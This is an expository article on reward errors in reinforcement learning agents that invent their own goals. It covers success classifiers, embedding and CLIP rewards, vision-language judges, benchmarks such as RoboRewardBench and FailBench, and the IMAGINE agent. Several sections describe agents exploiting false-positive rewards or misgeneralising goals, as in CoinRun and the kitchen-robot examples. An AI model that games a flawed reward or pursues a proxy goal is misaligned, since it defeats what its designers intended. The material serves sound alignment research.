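# Errors in learned rewards for agents that discover their own goals

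## Agents that choose their own goals and learn the rewards for them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually an engineer chooses the agent's goal and writes a reward function, code that rewards the agent for achieving it. Some agents instead find or invent goals while they train, practise them, and score their own attempts. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call such agents autotelic, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal).

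An autotelic agent needs a way to tell whether it has reached a goal that nobody planned for. The agents covered here use a reward model, a learned function that scores how well behaviour meets a goal. The agent trains on this score even when it differs from the true reward, which is what the behaviour would earn if somebody correctly judged how well it met the goal.

### States, actions and a reward for each goal

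Take a household robot that is learning its way around a kitchen. At any moment the kitchen is in some state *s*, which covers the position of the robot's arm, the place of the mug, whether the dishwasher door stands open. The robot takes an action *a*, such as moving its gripper a few centimetres, and the kitchen passes into a new state *s′*. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, written π. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

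return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a constant, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, so a robot gets a higher return if it puts the mug away sooner.

A robot with many goals needs a goal-conditioned reward R(s, g), which gives the reward for being in state *s* when the goal is *g*. It also needs a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), which takes the goal as an input, so that the same network can move the mug towards the dishwasher under one goal and towards the cupboard under another. In the simplest case, R(s, g) is a yes-or-no test of whether the goal has been reached. The survey by Colas and colleagues defines a goal as a compact code (say, a vector computed from the sentence "put the mug in the dishwasher") paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal, so an agent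 that has the sentence but cannot measure progress towards it does not yet have a goal.

Household goals are harder to score than the notation suggests. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that many different states can satisfy a goal like washing the dishes, and a single state can satisfy several goals. A mug is in the dishwasher whether it sits on the top rack or the bottom one, and either state may also satisfy "clear the counter". Other goals can't be judged from the final state. If the instruction is to open the dishwasher and close it again, the kitchen looks the same afterwards as before, so the reward has to depend on the trajectory, the record of the whole attempt, and not on *s* alone.

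### The training loop

Most autotelic agents follow some version of the same loop. For the kitchen robot it goes like this:

1. A goal enters the robot's repertoire. The robot may observe an outcome (the mug ended up in the sink), receive a description of one from a person, or invent one by recombining goals it already has. Any goal that arrives in this way during training is a discovered goal.
2. The robot selects one goal from the repertoire to practise.
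3. It attempts the goal, using its current policy, and stores the trajectory in memory.
4. The reward model scores the attempt.
5. The robot reuses the trajectory as training data for other goals that it did reach, or might have reached. This is hindsight relabelling.
6. The robot updates its policy from the scored data. It also updates its set of goals and, in many designs, the reward model.

IMAGINE and LMA3 both fit this pattern. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, which forms new goals by swapping words between sentences. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMA3, in which a language model both proposes goals and scores them. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) applied a similar arrangement to 3D video games.

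Goal selection matters because practice time is limited. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) compares three ways of choosing goals. The first picks goals uniformly at random, and the second favours regions of the goal space that the agent has seldom visited. The third favours goals of medium difficulty by giving each region a weight of 1 / (|p − p*| + ε)ⁿ, where p is the agent's success rate there, p* is a target rate, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and n sets how sharply the weight falls as p moves away from p*. If a reward model determines which attempts count as successes, its errors change p and therefore which goals the agent practises next.

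Hindsight relabelling multiplies the number of judgements that the loop requires. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version with an example from hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right. The player's goal influences what the player does but not how the puck slides, so the same trajectory is valid evidence about both nets. In the kitchen, an attempt to load the dishwasher that leaves the mug on the counter becomes a successful example of "put the mug on the counter".

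Relabelling can help a lot when success is rare. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it on a string of n bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the agent received −1 at every step until the string matched a target. A standard deep Q-network, an agent that learns to estimate the return of each action, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved the task up to 50 bits. On long strings, the ordinary agent only ever receives −1, so it has nothing to learn from. Relabelling treats the final string of each attempt as the target, so that the attempt counts as a success.

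All this assumes that someone can tell which goals a trajectory reached. Andrychowicz and colleagues assumed a known reward function and a known mapping from each state to a goal it satisfies. Matthews and colleagues state that relabelling requires "oracle access" to the goal-conditioned reward, and their own method relies heavily on this access. They wrote 512 goals for Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon exploration, and trained a network that learns about every goal from every step. Training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than relabelling each step separately for all 512. In Craftax, an exact check can verify each goal from what the agent observes. A learned reward model used in place of that check would have to produce 512 scores for every step, and any wrong scores would be used in training.

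A wrong score also spreads. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a, g) of the return that follows from action *a* in state *s* under goal *g*, and each update pulls this estimate towards

R(s′, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

that is, the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of the best next action *a′*. Suppose the reward model pays out wrongly when the robot sets the mug down beside the dishwasher. The update raises the value of setting it down there. Later updates raise the value of carrying it there, then of picking it up with that destination ahead, and so on back through the attempt.

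### Why engineers cannot write every reward in advance

Writing the reward by hand avoids the errors of a learned model. This is laborious but possible for a single task. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project whose cost function for stacking one brick on another had five terms, each of which needed careful weighting. When an agent keeps finding new goals, however, its designer can't write all the rewards in advance, because some of the goals aren't yet known.

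Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for a given observer if, after any time *t*, it eventually produces something that the observer considers new. In the goal-conditioned case, open-ended learning is learning in which the goals come from such a process. The number of distinct goals therefore has no upper limit, so no finite list of hand-written rewards, one per goal, can cover them all. Sigaud and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier definition of the field, in which each task came with its own external reward function: designers cannot supply rewards in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate.

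This argument has a gap, because a single hand-written rule can cover infinitely many goals if they all have the same form. "Move at speed v" is a different goal for every v, and one line of code scores them all. Sigaud and colleagues accept that such cases meet their definition but regard them as trivial. Åström and colleagues use a rule of this type. Their agent's goals are possible observations, and a goal counts as reached when the current observation matches it, exactly in grid worlds and within some distance in continuous ones. This worked fairly well on small problems. On a grid with a cliff to avoid, the agent found the best route sooner than an ordinary agent trained on the task's own reward, but on a slippery grid it took two to three times as long to reach a similar score.

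Their third test shows a case where a generic rule doesn't fit the task. A car had to build up momentum to climb a steep hill, and it only needed to get far enough up. But each observation included both position and velocity, so every goal specified both. A car that crosses the summit at the wrong speed has done the task but can still miss the goal point. The mismatch would be far worse for "wash the dishes", since no single target observation, or fixed distance from one, distinguishes kitchens with clean dishes from other kitchens. Craftax avoids this problem with hand-written checks for 512 varied goals, which is feasible because the game provides exact data on things like the contents of the inventory, unlike a camera in a kitchen.

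So the variety of goals is a stronger reason to learn rewards than their number. When goals differ in kind, and especially when they are given as sentences, the agent needs a function that can score attempts at goals its designers never saw. Researchers have built three main kinds. A success classifier takes the goal and a state or trajectory, and outputs whether the goal was reached. An embedding reward maps the state and the goal to points in a common space and gives a higher reward the closer together they are, or a fixed reward once the distance falls below a threshold. The third kind is a language model or a vision-language model (trained on text together with images or video) that is prompted or fine-tuned to judge a record of the attempt.

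### False positives and false negatives

Any of these models can differ from the true reward, which is called reward misspecification. When the reward is yes-or-no, the error is either a yes that should be a no or a no that should be a yes.

| | The reward model gives a reward | The reward model gives no reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The mug is in the dishwasher** | Correct | False negative: the robot reached the goal and gets nothing |
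| **The mug is not in the dishwasher** | False positive: the robot gets a reward for a failure | Correct |

Graded rewards, such as a distance, can be wrong by varying amounts. The two terms apply to these rewards once a threshold turns them into a success or a failure.

The share of rewards that are false depends on how often the agent truly succeeds, as well as on the reward model's error rate. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 attempts at a new goal and reaches it in 20, and the reward model is wrong 5% of the time on successes and failures alike. The model rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so nearly three quarters of the 68 rewards are false. Once the robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 attempts, the same model gives 760 correct rewards and 10 false ones. Its rewards are therefore much less reliable when the robot starts learning a goal than when it usually succeeds. An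 agent that keeps discovering goals is always starting to learn some of them, so it keeps receiving these less reliable rewards.

### When the reward is right and the agent still learns the wrong goal

An agent can do the wrong thing even when its rewards are correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued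 to the end of the level.

Every reward in that training run was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards, and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from misspecification, where the feedback is incorrect, because here the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. The paper also requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. Under this condition, a robot that cannot grip an unfamiliar mug lacks a skill and is not a case of goal misgeneralisation.

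The two errors therefore need different remedies. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Those few levels were enough to separate the two goals because the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin wherever it was. If a faulty reward model had instead rewarded reaching the wall, moving the coin would have made no difference, and running to the wall would still have earned the agent the most reward.

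The distinction between misspecification and generalisation failure is less clear for autotelic agents than in CoinRun, for two reasons. First, a reward model is itself learned, so it can generalise badly. If it saw only white mugs in training and fails to recognise a blue one, the reward model has failed to generalise, but for the policy, which receives the wrong reward, the error counts as misspecification. Second, these agents may not have separate periods of training and use. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learned in one unbroken run and was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and then received almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. The reward was correct throughout,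 and the agent's own progress had created the new situation.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that both failures can occur in the same system, and that either alone is enough to make an agent pursue the wrong thing. For example, the kitchen robot's reward model might learn to give a reward whenever the dishwasher door is shut, with or without a mug inside. If the dishwasher was to the left of the sink in every training kitchen, the policy might also learn to shut whatever door is there. In a kitchen with a cupboard in that spot, the robot would then shut the cupboard, which its owner doesn't want and the reward model doesn't reward. Correcting only the reward model would leave the robot shutting whatever door is to the left of the sink, while training in more varied kitchens without correcting the reward model would produce a robot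 that reliably shuts empty dishwashers.

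## How each kind of learned reward makes mistakes

### Success classifiers

A success classifier takes an image of the current state, along with the goal if it has to judge more than one, and outputs the probability that the agent has reached the goal. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set out the usual recipe for a single goal. A person collects images s₁, s₂, … and labels each one y = 1 for a success or y = 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the classifier to minimise a classification loss such as cross-entropy:

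loss = − Σₙ [ yₙ log p(sₙ) + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − p(sₙ)) ]

Here p(s) is the probability of success that the classifier gives to image *s*. Only the first term counts for a success and only the second for a failure, so the loss is small when p is near 1 on the successes and near 0 on the failures. During reinforcement learning, the agent's reward is

r(s) = log p(s).

The log-probability is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, about −0.7 at p = 0.5 and −4.6 at p = 0.01. Singh and colleagues note that it often rises smoothly as the agent nears the goal, which gives the agent some guidance before it first succeeds.

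The loss is a sum over only the labelled images, so two classifiers that agree on those images have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other image. Suppose someone trains a classifier for "put the mug in the dishwasher" on photos of mugs in a white wire rack (successes) and mugs on a bare counter (failures). Both "the mug is in the dishwasher" and "there is white wire around the mug" fit these labels perfectly. The CoinRun agent faced the same ambiguity between the coin and the wall, but here the ambiguity affects the reward itself.

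An unfamiliar state can even score higher than a real success. Suppose a simple classifier computes one number x from the image, a measure of how much white wire surrounds the mug, and outputs p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)). If the successes have x = 2 and the failures x = −2, a real success gets p = 0.98. A mug in a white wire fruit basket, with x = 5, gets p = 0.99995. Training has fixed the border between the two groups, and the classifier's confidence grows with distance from that border, even far from any labelled image. No term in the loss pushes p down for the basket unless the training data includes a photo of it labelled as a failure.

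Singh and colleagues conclude that ruling out these false positives would require negative examples covering the whole state space, but there are too many ways of failing to load a dishwasher to photograph them all. The classifier can also produce false negatives, for instance by giving a low score to a mug that lies on its side in the rack. But training pushes the policy towards high scores, so it tends to find the false positives.

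### Distances between images

An embedding reward needs no labelled successes. If the goal is itself an image, the agent can measure how far its current view is from that image. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, because two similar arrangements of a room can produce very different pixels, so researchers first compress each image with a learned encoder. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, did this in an agent named RIG. Its encoder *e* is one half of a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns an image into a short vector, its code, and a second network tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training favours accurate rebuilding and also keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, from which the agent can later draw new goals. The reward is the negative distance between two codes:

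r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, kept RIG's encoder but derived the reward from information theory. An agent that reliably reaches its goals ends up in states from which an observer could work out what the goal was, so they rewarded it with log q(g | s), the log-probability of the goal given the state. Their encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance σ², which gives

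log q(g | s) = constant − ‖e(s) − e(g)‖² / 2σ².

This ranks states in the same order as RIG's distance. It was accurate enough for a real robot to learn to open a door from camera images, with a 95% success rate and no hand-written reward.

These distances go wrong when the object that matters is small. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a mug of 5 by 5 pixels takes up 0.25% of the area, while a robot arm might take up 15%. An autoencoder that leaves the mug out of its code can still rebuild the image almost as accurately. As *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) points out, two drastically different states may differ by only a few pixels.

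Even when the code includes the mug, the arm's position can affect the reward more. Suppose moving the arm across the image shifts the code by 6 units, and moving the mug from the counter to the rack shifts it by 1. The goal image shows the mug in the rack and the arm folded away. A robot that folds its arm but leaves the mug on the counter gets a reward of −1, while one that has just put the mug in the rack, with its arm still stretched out, gets −6.

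Robots in experiments have behaved as this arithmetic predicts. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) introduced LEXA, an agent that can use the cosine of the angle between two codes as its reward. With this reward, its policies ignored objects, because the robot controls its own position directly and can match that part of the goal image much more easily. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) found that the same reward gave the best results on Reacher, where only the agent moves, but failed on the tasks where the image held both an arm and an object.

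LEXA can also measure distance as the number of time steps that a network predicts between two states. An arm can cross the image in a few steps, so this distance depends little on the arm's position and more on the objects. But the network learns these times from the agent's past behaviour, so its predictions depend on what the agent happened to do. In the 2024 comparison, this version generally did worse than the alternatives, perhaps because it needs more data.

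Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *ROLL*, removed the arm and the background from the image and computed the distance using only the remaining object. Their agent learned much faster than earlier ones on several simulated tasks. But removing the arm created a new error, because when the arm passed in front of the object, the remaining image could be empty and its code meaningless. The researchers added a network with memory that estimates the hidden object's position from its position a moment before. The method also assumes that the background never moves, which is not true in a kitchen with people in it.

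An encoder can also fail on states that were absent from its training data. Nair and colleagues warn that the policy may reach such states as it improves, and that their codes are arbitrary. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, add that a learned representation is not guaranteed to suit rewards, because it was trained for a different purpose. Their alternative gives a reward only when the current observation is identical to the goal observation. This rules out false positives, but two camera images almost never match exactly, so nearly every success becomes a false negative. Their agent could learn only because hindsight relabelling supplied exact matches. Loosening the threshold for a match reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

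### Similarity between behaviour and a sentence

When the goal is a sentence, the agent needs a second encoder that maps text into the same space as images or video. CLIP is a widely used pair of such encoders, trained on images and their captions so that matching pairs point in similar directions. With *f* for the encoder of the trajectory τ and *h* for the encoder of the instruction *l*, the reward is the cosine similarity

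r(τ, l) = f(τ) · h(l) / (‖f(τ)‖ ‖h(l)‖),

which is 1 when the two codes point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways this measure gives false positives. State entanglement occurs when a trajectory has high similarity to the instruction but leads to the wrong state. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" call for different outcomes, but they share nearly all their words and can have nearly the same code. Composition insensitivity occurs when the similarity is high even though the agent skipped part of the task or did the parts in the wrong order. A robot told to turn off a machine and then repair it may get a high score for repairing it first.

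Composition insensitivity can arise from simple geometry. Suppose the encoders just add the codes of the separate steps, and the codes for "open the dishwasher" and "put in the mug" are equally long and at right angles. The code for the instruction to do both is then the sum of the two. A robot that only opens the dishwasher still gets a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. A robot that does both in the wrong order gets a cosine of 1, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Real encoders are more complicated, but Huang and colleagues note that compact sentence and image codes are largely insensitive to sequence.

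They tested for both failures in three games: Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft), Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid, a set of grid-world navigation tasks. They took matching pairs of trajectory and instruction and altered one side so that the behaviour no longer did what the sentence asked. Here are the four alterations, with kitchen examples in place of the games:

| Alteration | What the robot does | Instruction | Failure tested |
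|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Opens the dishwasher | "Do not open the dishwasher" | State entanglement |
| Reversal | The recording of opening it, played backwards | "Open the dishwasher" | State entanglement |
| Reordering | Puts in the mug, then adds soap | "Add soap, then put in the mug" | Composition insensitivity |
| Truncation | Adds soap | "Add soap, then put in the mug" | Composition insensitivity |

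The reward models should have scored the altered pairs as low as unrelated pairs, but they gave them high scores, even though the researchers had fine-tuned them on expert play from the games. During training in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, it also received mistaken rewards over large areas of the screen, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the models also missed many real successes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, which were unlike anything in the models' original training images.

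The encoders in these tests, CLIP and a video version named X-CLIP, date from 2021 and 2022. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP with newer models that generate text. Each model saw 100 pairs of images from each of ten simulated tasks and chose the image in each pair that was closer to the goal. On nine of the tasks CLIP was right between 47% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the tenth, opening a drawer, it was right only 7% of the time. This means CLIP was ranking the images backwards, so its reward would have fallen as the drawer opened. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose VLM from Google, scored 84% on the drawer and between 70% and 91% across the ten tasks. But Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model that also generates text, did little better than guessing, scoring between 50% and 54% on every task.

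### Vision-language models as judges

A VLM that generates text can read the instruction and the video together, without first reducing each to a single vector. In the most common arrangement the input is the instruction *l* and a series of frames o₁, …, o_T, with a prompt that explains the scale, and the output is a score:

R(o₁, …, o_T, l) = k, where k is a whole number from 1 to 5.

Other versions have the model output a number between 0 and 1 at each frame, or measure how strongly it favours the answer "True" when asked whether the video matches the instruction.

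Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested both prompted and fine-tuned models on recordings of real robots. They began in simulation, to choose a scale. On three tasks they fine-tuned a VLM to predict either plain success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five steps, and then trained robots on each. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own true reward, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. They also found that more accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. They chose the five-step scale because people can label it more consistently than a continuous one:

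- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet
- 4: a single minor requirement unmet
- 5: all requirements met

Their main source of videos, Open X-Embodiment, consists of successful demonstrations, so a model could do well on it by always answering 5. The researchers made failures from these successes in two ways. First, they kept the video and changed the instruction, which is hindsight relabelling in reverse. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Second, they kept the instruction and cut the video short. Another source, RoboArena, already contained natural failures that people had scored for progress.

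The resulting benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked each one. A model's result is its mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the correct one:

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|

If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two of their own, RoboReward 4B and 8B. They made these by fine-tuning the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 examples. The table gives some of the results (lower is better).

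| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

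A model's error can vary widely between data sources, which an average doesn't show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.21 to 1.37. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model will judge a particular robot accurately in a particular setting.

GPT-5 mini's second place should be treated with some caution. Lee and colleagues used the model to analyse the videos, plan the altered instructions and filter the labels, and the people who checked the examples could see its reasoning, so labels that agreed with GPT-5 mini were more likely to be kept. The overall error also weights all 23 data sources equally, so RoboArena gets about 4% of the weight even though it supplies over a third of the examples and most of the natural failures.

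*RoboReward* also illustrates why negative examples matter. When the researchers trained the 4B model without the altered instructions and shortened videos, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. That is worse than always answering 3 would be if the scores were evenly spread. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.797 against 0.806). The model had seen only successes from Open X-Embodiment, so it had no good basis for recognising failures on those robots.

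#### Three wrong scores from a robotics model

Lee and colleagues examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained on robotics data to estimate progress, among other things. In one video, the task was to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and fell to one side, and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave a score of 5 out of 5. In another, the robot did open the drawer, and the model gave a score of 2. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The video ended with the monkey still in the air above it, but the model gave a score of 5.

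The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects well, down to the label on a can of green beans. But it said that the gripper closed around the handle and dragged the box, which never happened. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper about to grasp the handle. In the third video, it said that the robot had placed the monkey on the towel. In two of the three cases, the model seems to have supplied the usual ending when the frames did not show the ending clearly.

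If such errors come from failing to follow events, models that follow events better should score attempts more accurately. *Robo2Process* (2026) found that, among 11 open models, those that did better on questions about the course of a manipulation had lower errors on RoboRewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because more capable models may be better at both tasks.

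#### What the scores did for a real robot

To test whether the differences matter in practice, Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded. After training, they ran 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
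| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B's rewards brought the robot most of the way to the level it reached with a person's. Gemini's rewards made almost no difference on the monkey task, where the gain from 5% to 10% is one extra success. They helped a good deal on the drawer task, although the paper calls the improvement minimal. RoboReward 8B had not been trained on either setting, but more than 3,800 of its training examples came from the same type of arm.

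Later reward models have not clearly outperformed RoboReward in this kind of test. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trained simulated robots with four different progress rewards and otherwise identical settings. The robots succeeded 53% of the time with RoboReward 8B and between 51% and 59% with the others. The comparison used one trained robot per reward model, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

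### Which errors newer models have reduced

A broader test in September 2026 ranked models very differently from RoboRewardBench. For *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, for which guessing gives 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash, twelfth of 22 on RoboRewardBench, came first with 0.77. RoboReward 8B came seventh with 0.62. The researchers could compare five specialised models with the general models they were built from, and all five did worse.

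The two benchmarks measure different skills, which may explain part of the reversal. A model can be good at telling a 2 from a 3 and poor at telling a 4 from a 5, and only the second skill matters for a yes-or-no verdict. The benchmarks also differ in how their failures arose. Three quarters of those in FailBench occurred naturally, while most of the data sources in RoboRewardBench contain failures that Lee and colleagues constructed. Navasardyan and colleagues argue that constructed failures can contain traces of how they were made, and that a model can score well by recognising these traces. RoboReward 8B learned from failures constructed by the same procedure as those in RoboRewardBench. It plainly learned more than traces, or the real robot would not have improved so much, but its lead on that benchmark probably overstates how well it judges unfamiliar robots.

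Even an accuracy of 0.77 is low for a reward. In the earlier example, the robot reaches a new goal in 20 of 1,000 attempts. If a judge with this accuracy has the same error rate on successes and failures, it gives the robot about 15 correct rewards and 225 false ones. The models in FailBench also tended to output "success" when the evidence was unclear, which would increase the number of false rewards.

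Accuracy depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot or task. The best judges were close to perfect when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to guessing when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone fully into its hole or a gripper was really holding a part. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks of this type. More reasoning did not help; wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome improved the best model by only a little over two percentage points.

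Some judges also assume that the robot did what the instruction says. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was unfolding the shirt, and asked for a reward at each step. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement would have earned a reward. In one of their robot experiments, a method built on a smaller VLM gave high rewards for picking up either an ice cream cone or a banana. Two years earlier, Huang and colleagues had found that cosine similarity confused outcomes in much the same way.

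D&A, short for "describe and assess", uses separate VLM calls to describe the video and to judge it. One call describes the video without seeing the instruction, and the other writes down what success would look like and scores the description against it. With GPT-6 Astra, this method did better on RoboRewardBench than every other reward model in the comparison, including RoboReward. Even with Gemini 3 Flash, which came twelfth when Lee and colleagues prompted it directly, it roughly matched RoboReward. General models with suitable prompting have therefore caught up with specially trained ones on this benchmark. It is unclear whether they have also improved at judging contact, because Navasardyan and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o.

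## Why newly discovered goals are rewarded less accurately

In the tests of reward models described so far, people wrote the tasks, and a person or a simulator could determine whether each attempt succeeded. An agent that invents its own goals may have no such help. If the kitchen robot invents the goal "tidy the mugs", nobody will have labelled an attempt at it, and it isn't obvious what a correct label would be.

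### What counts as an error

One possible standard is what the goal's description means to people. Most of LMA3's goals, such as "waste food" and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish", could be judged only this way. Colas and colleagues point out that no objective test set exists for goals an agent chooses itself, so they used human labels to measure LMA3's reward errors. People can judge almost any goal they can put into words, but they may disagree about vague ones, for example about whether a mug upside down on the draining board is tidy.

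A stricter standard defines a goal by the states that satisfy it. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard in ScienceWorld, a text game about household science. A goal such as "a substance called water" counts as reached when those exact words appear in the game's description of the room. This check is unambiguous, but such a rule can differ from what people mean. Playground, the simulated world of the IMAGINE agent, has a fixed list of achievable goals. The list includes "go bottom left" but not "go left bottom", so the second phrase counts as unachievable, although most people would take it to mean the same place. "Grow any lamp" also makes sense to people, but no state satisfies it because lamps in Playground don't grow.

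It is also possible to have no outside standard at all. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, let the reward function itself define each skill. Their algorithm runs the current policy and stores what the agent observes as negative samples. The agent then takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm stores those observations as positive samples. A network R learns to output a constant *a* on the positive samples and −*a* on the negative ones, by minimising

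loss = mean over new negatives of (R(o) + a)² + mean over all negatives so far of (R(o) + a)² + mean over positives of (R(o) − a)².

The network therefore gives high rewards to observations just beyond what the agent can already reach. A new policy trains on these rewards, and the cycle repeats. The network does not check observations against a description, so it cannot give false positives or false negatives.

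In practice, Meier and Mujika still had preferences about what the agent learned. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first learned to lose all its lives. Random play loses lives easily, so the positive samples tended to show fewer lives than the negative ones. The network rewarded exactly this behavior, but losing lives wasted the start of each attempt and made exploration harder, so they cut the life counter out of the image. They had judged the skill by a standard that was not in the reward function. Anyone who wants to use an agent's skills will also judge them by such a standard, and false positives and false negatives only make sense when the goal has a meaning apart from the reward.

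### How IMAGINE invents goals and scores them

IMAGINE, from 2020, shows in detail how a learned reward handles invented goals. Each scene in its environment, Playground, contains three objects from 32 types, including animals, plants, furniture, food and water. The agent can move around, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Colas and colleagues reserved 64 of the 256 achievable goals for testing. After each attempt, a simulated partner acting as a parent describes each goal among the other 192 that the final state satisfies.

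The agent adds these sentences to its repertoire and stores them as positive examples for its reward model. If the partner does not mention a goal already in the repertoire, that goal becomes a negative example for the state. This inference is safe only because the partner never leaves anything out.

The reward model is a success classifier that judges one object at a time. An encoder turns the sentence into 100 numbers, and a small network turns those into a vector α of weights between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies the features of each object by these weights, and a second network *f*, the same one for every object, scores the result:

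rᵢ = f(α ⊙ sᵢ)

reward = 1 if any rᵢ is above 0.5, otherwise 0.

Here sᵢ holds the type, colour, position and size of object *i*, the agent's position, and how much these have changed since the attempt began. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For goals that begin with "grow", the trained weights pick out the change in size. Because *f* is shared, anything it learns about red cats can carry over to red trees.

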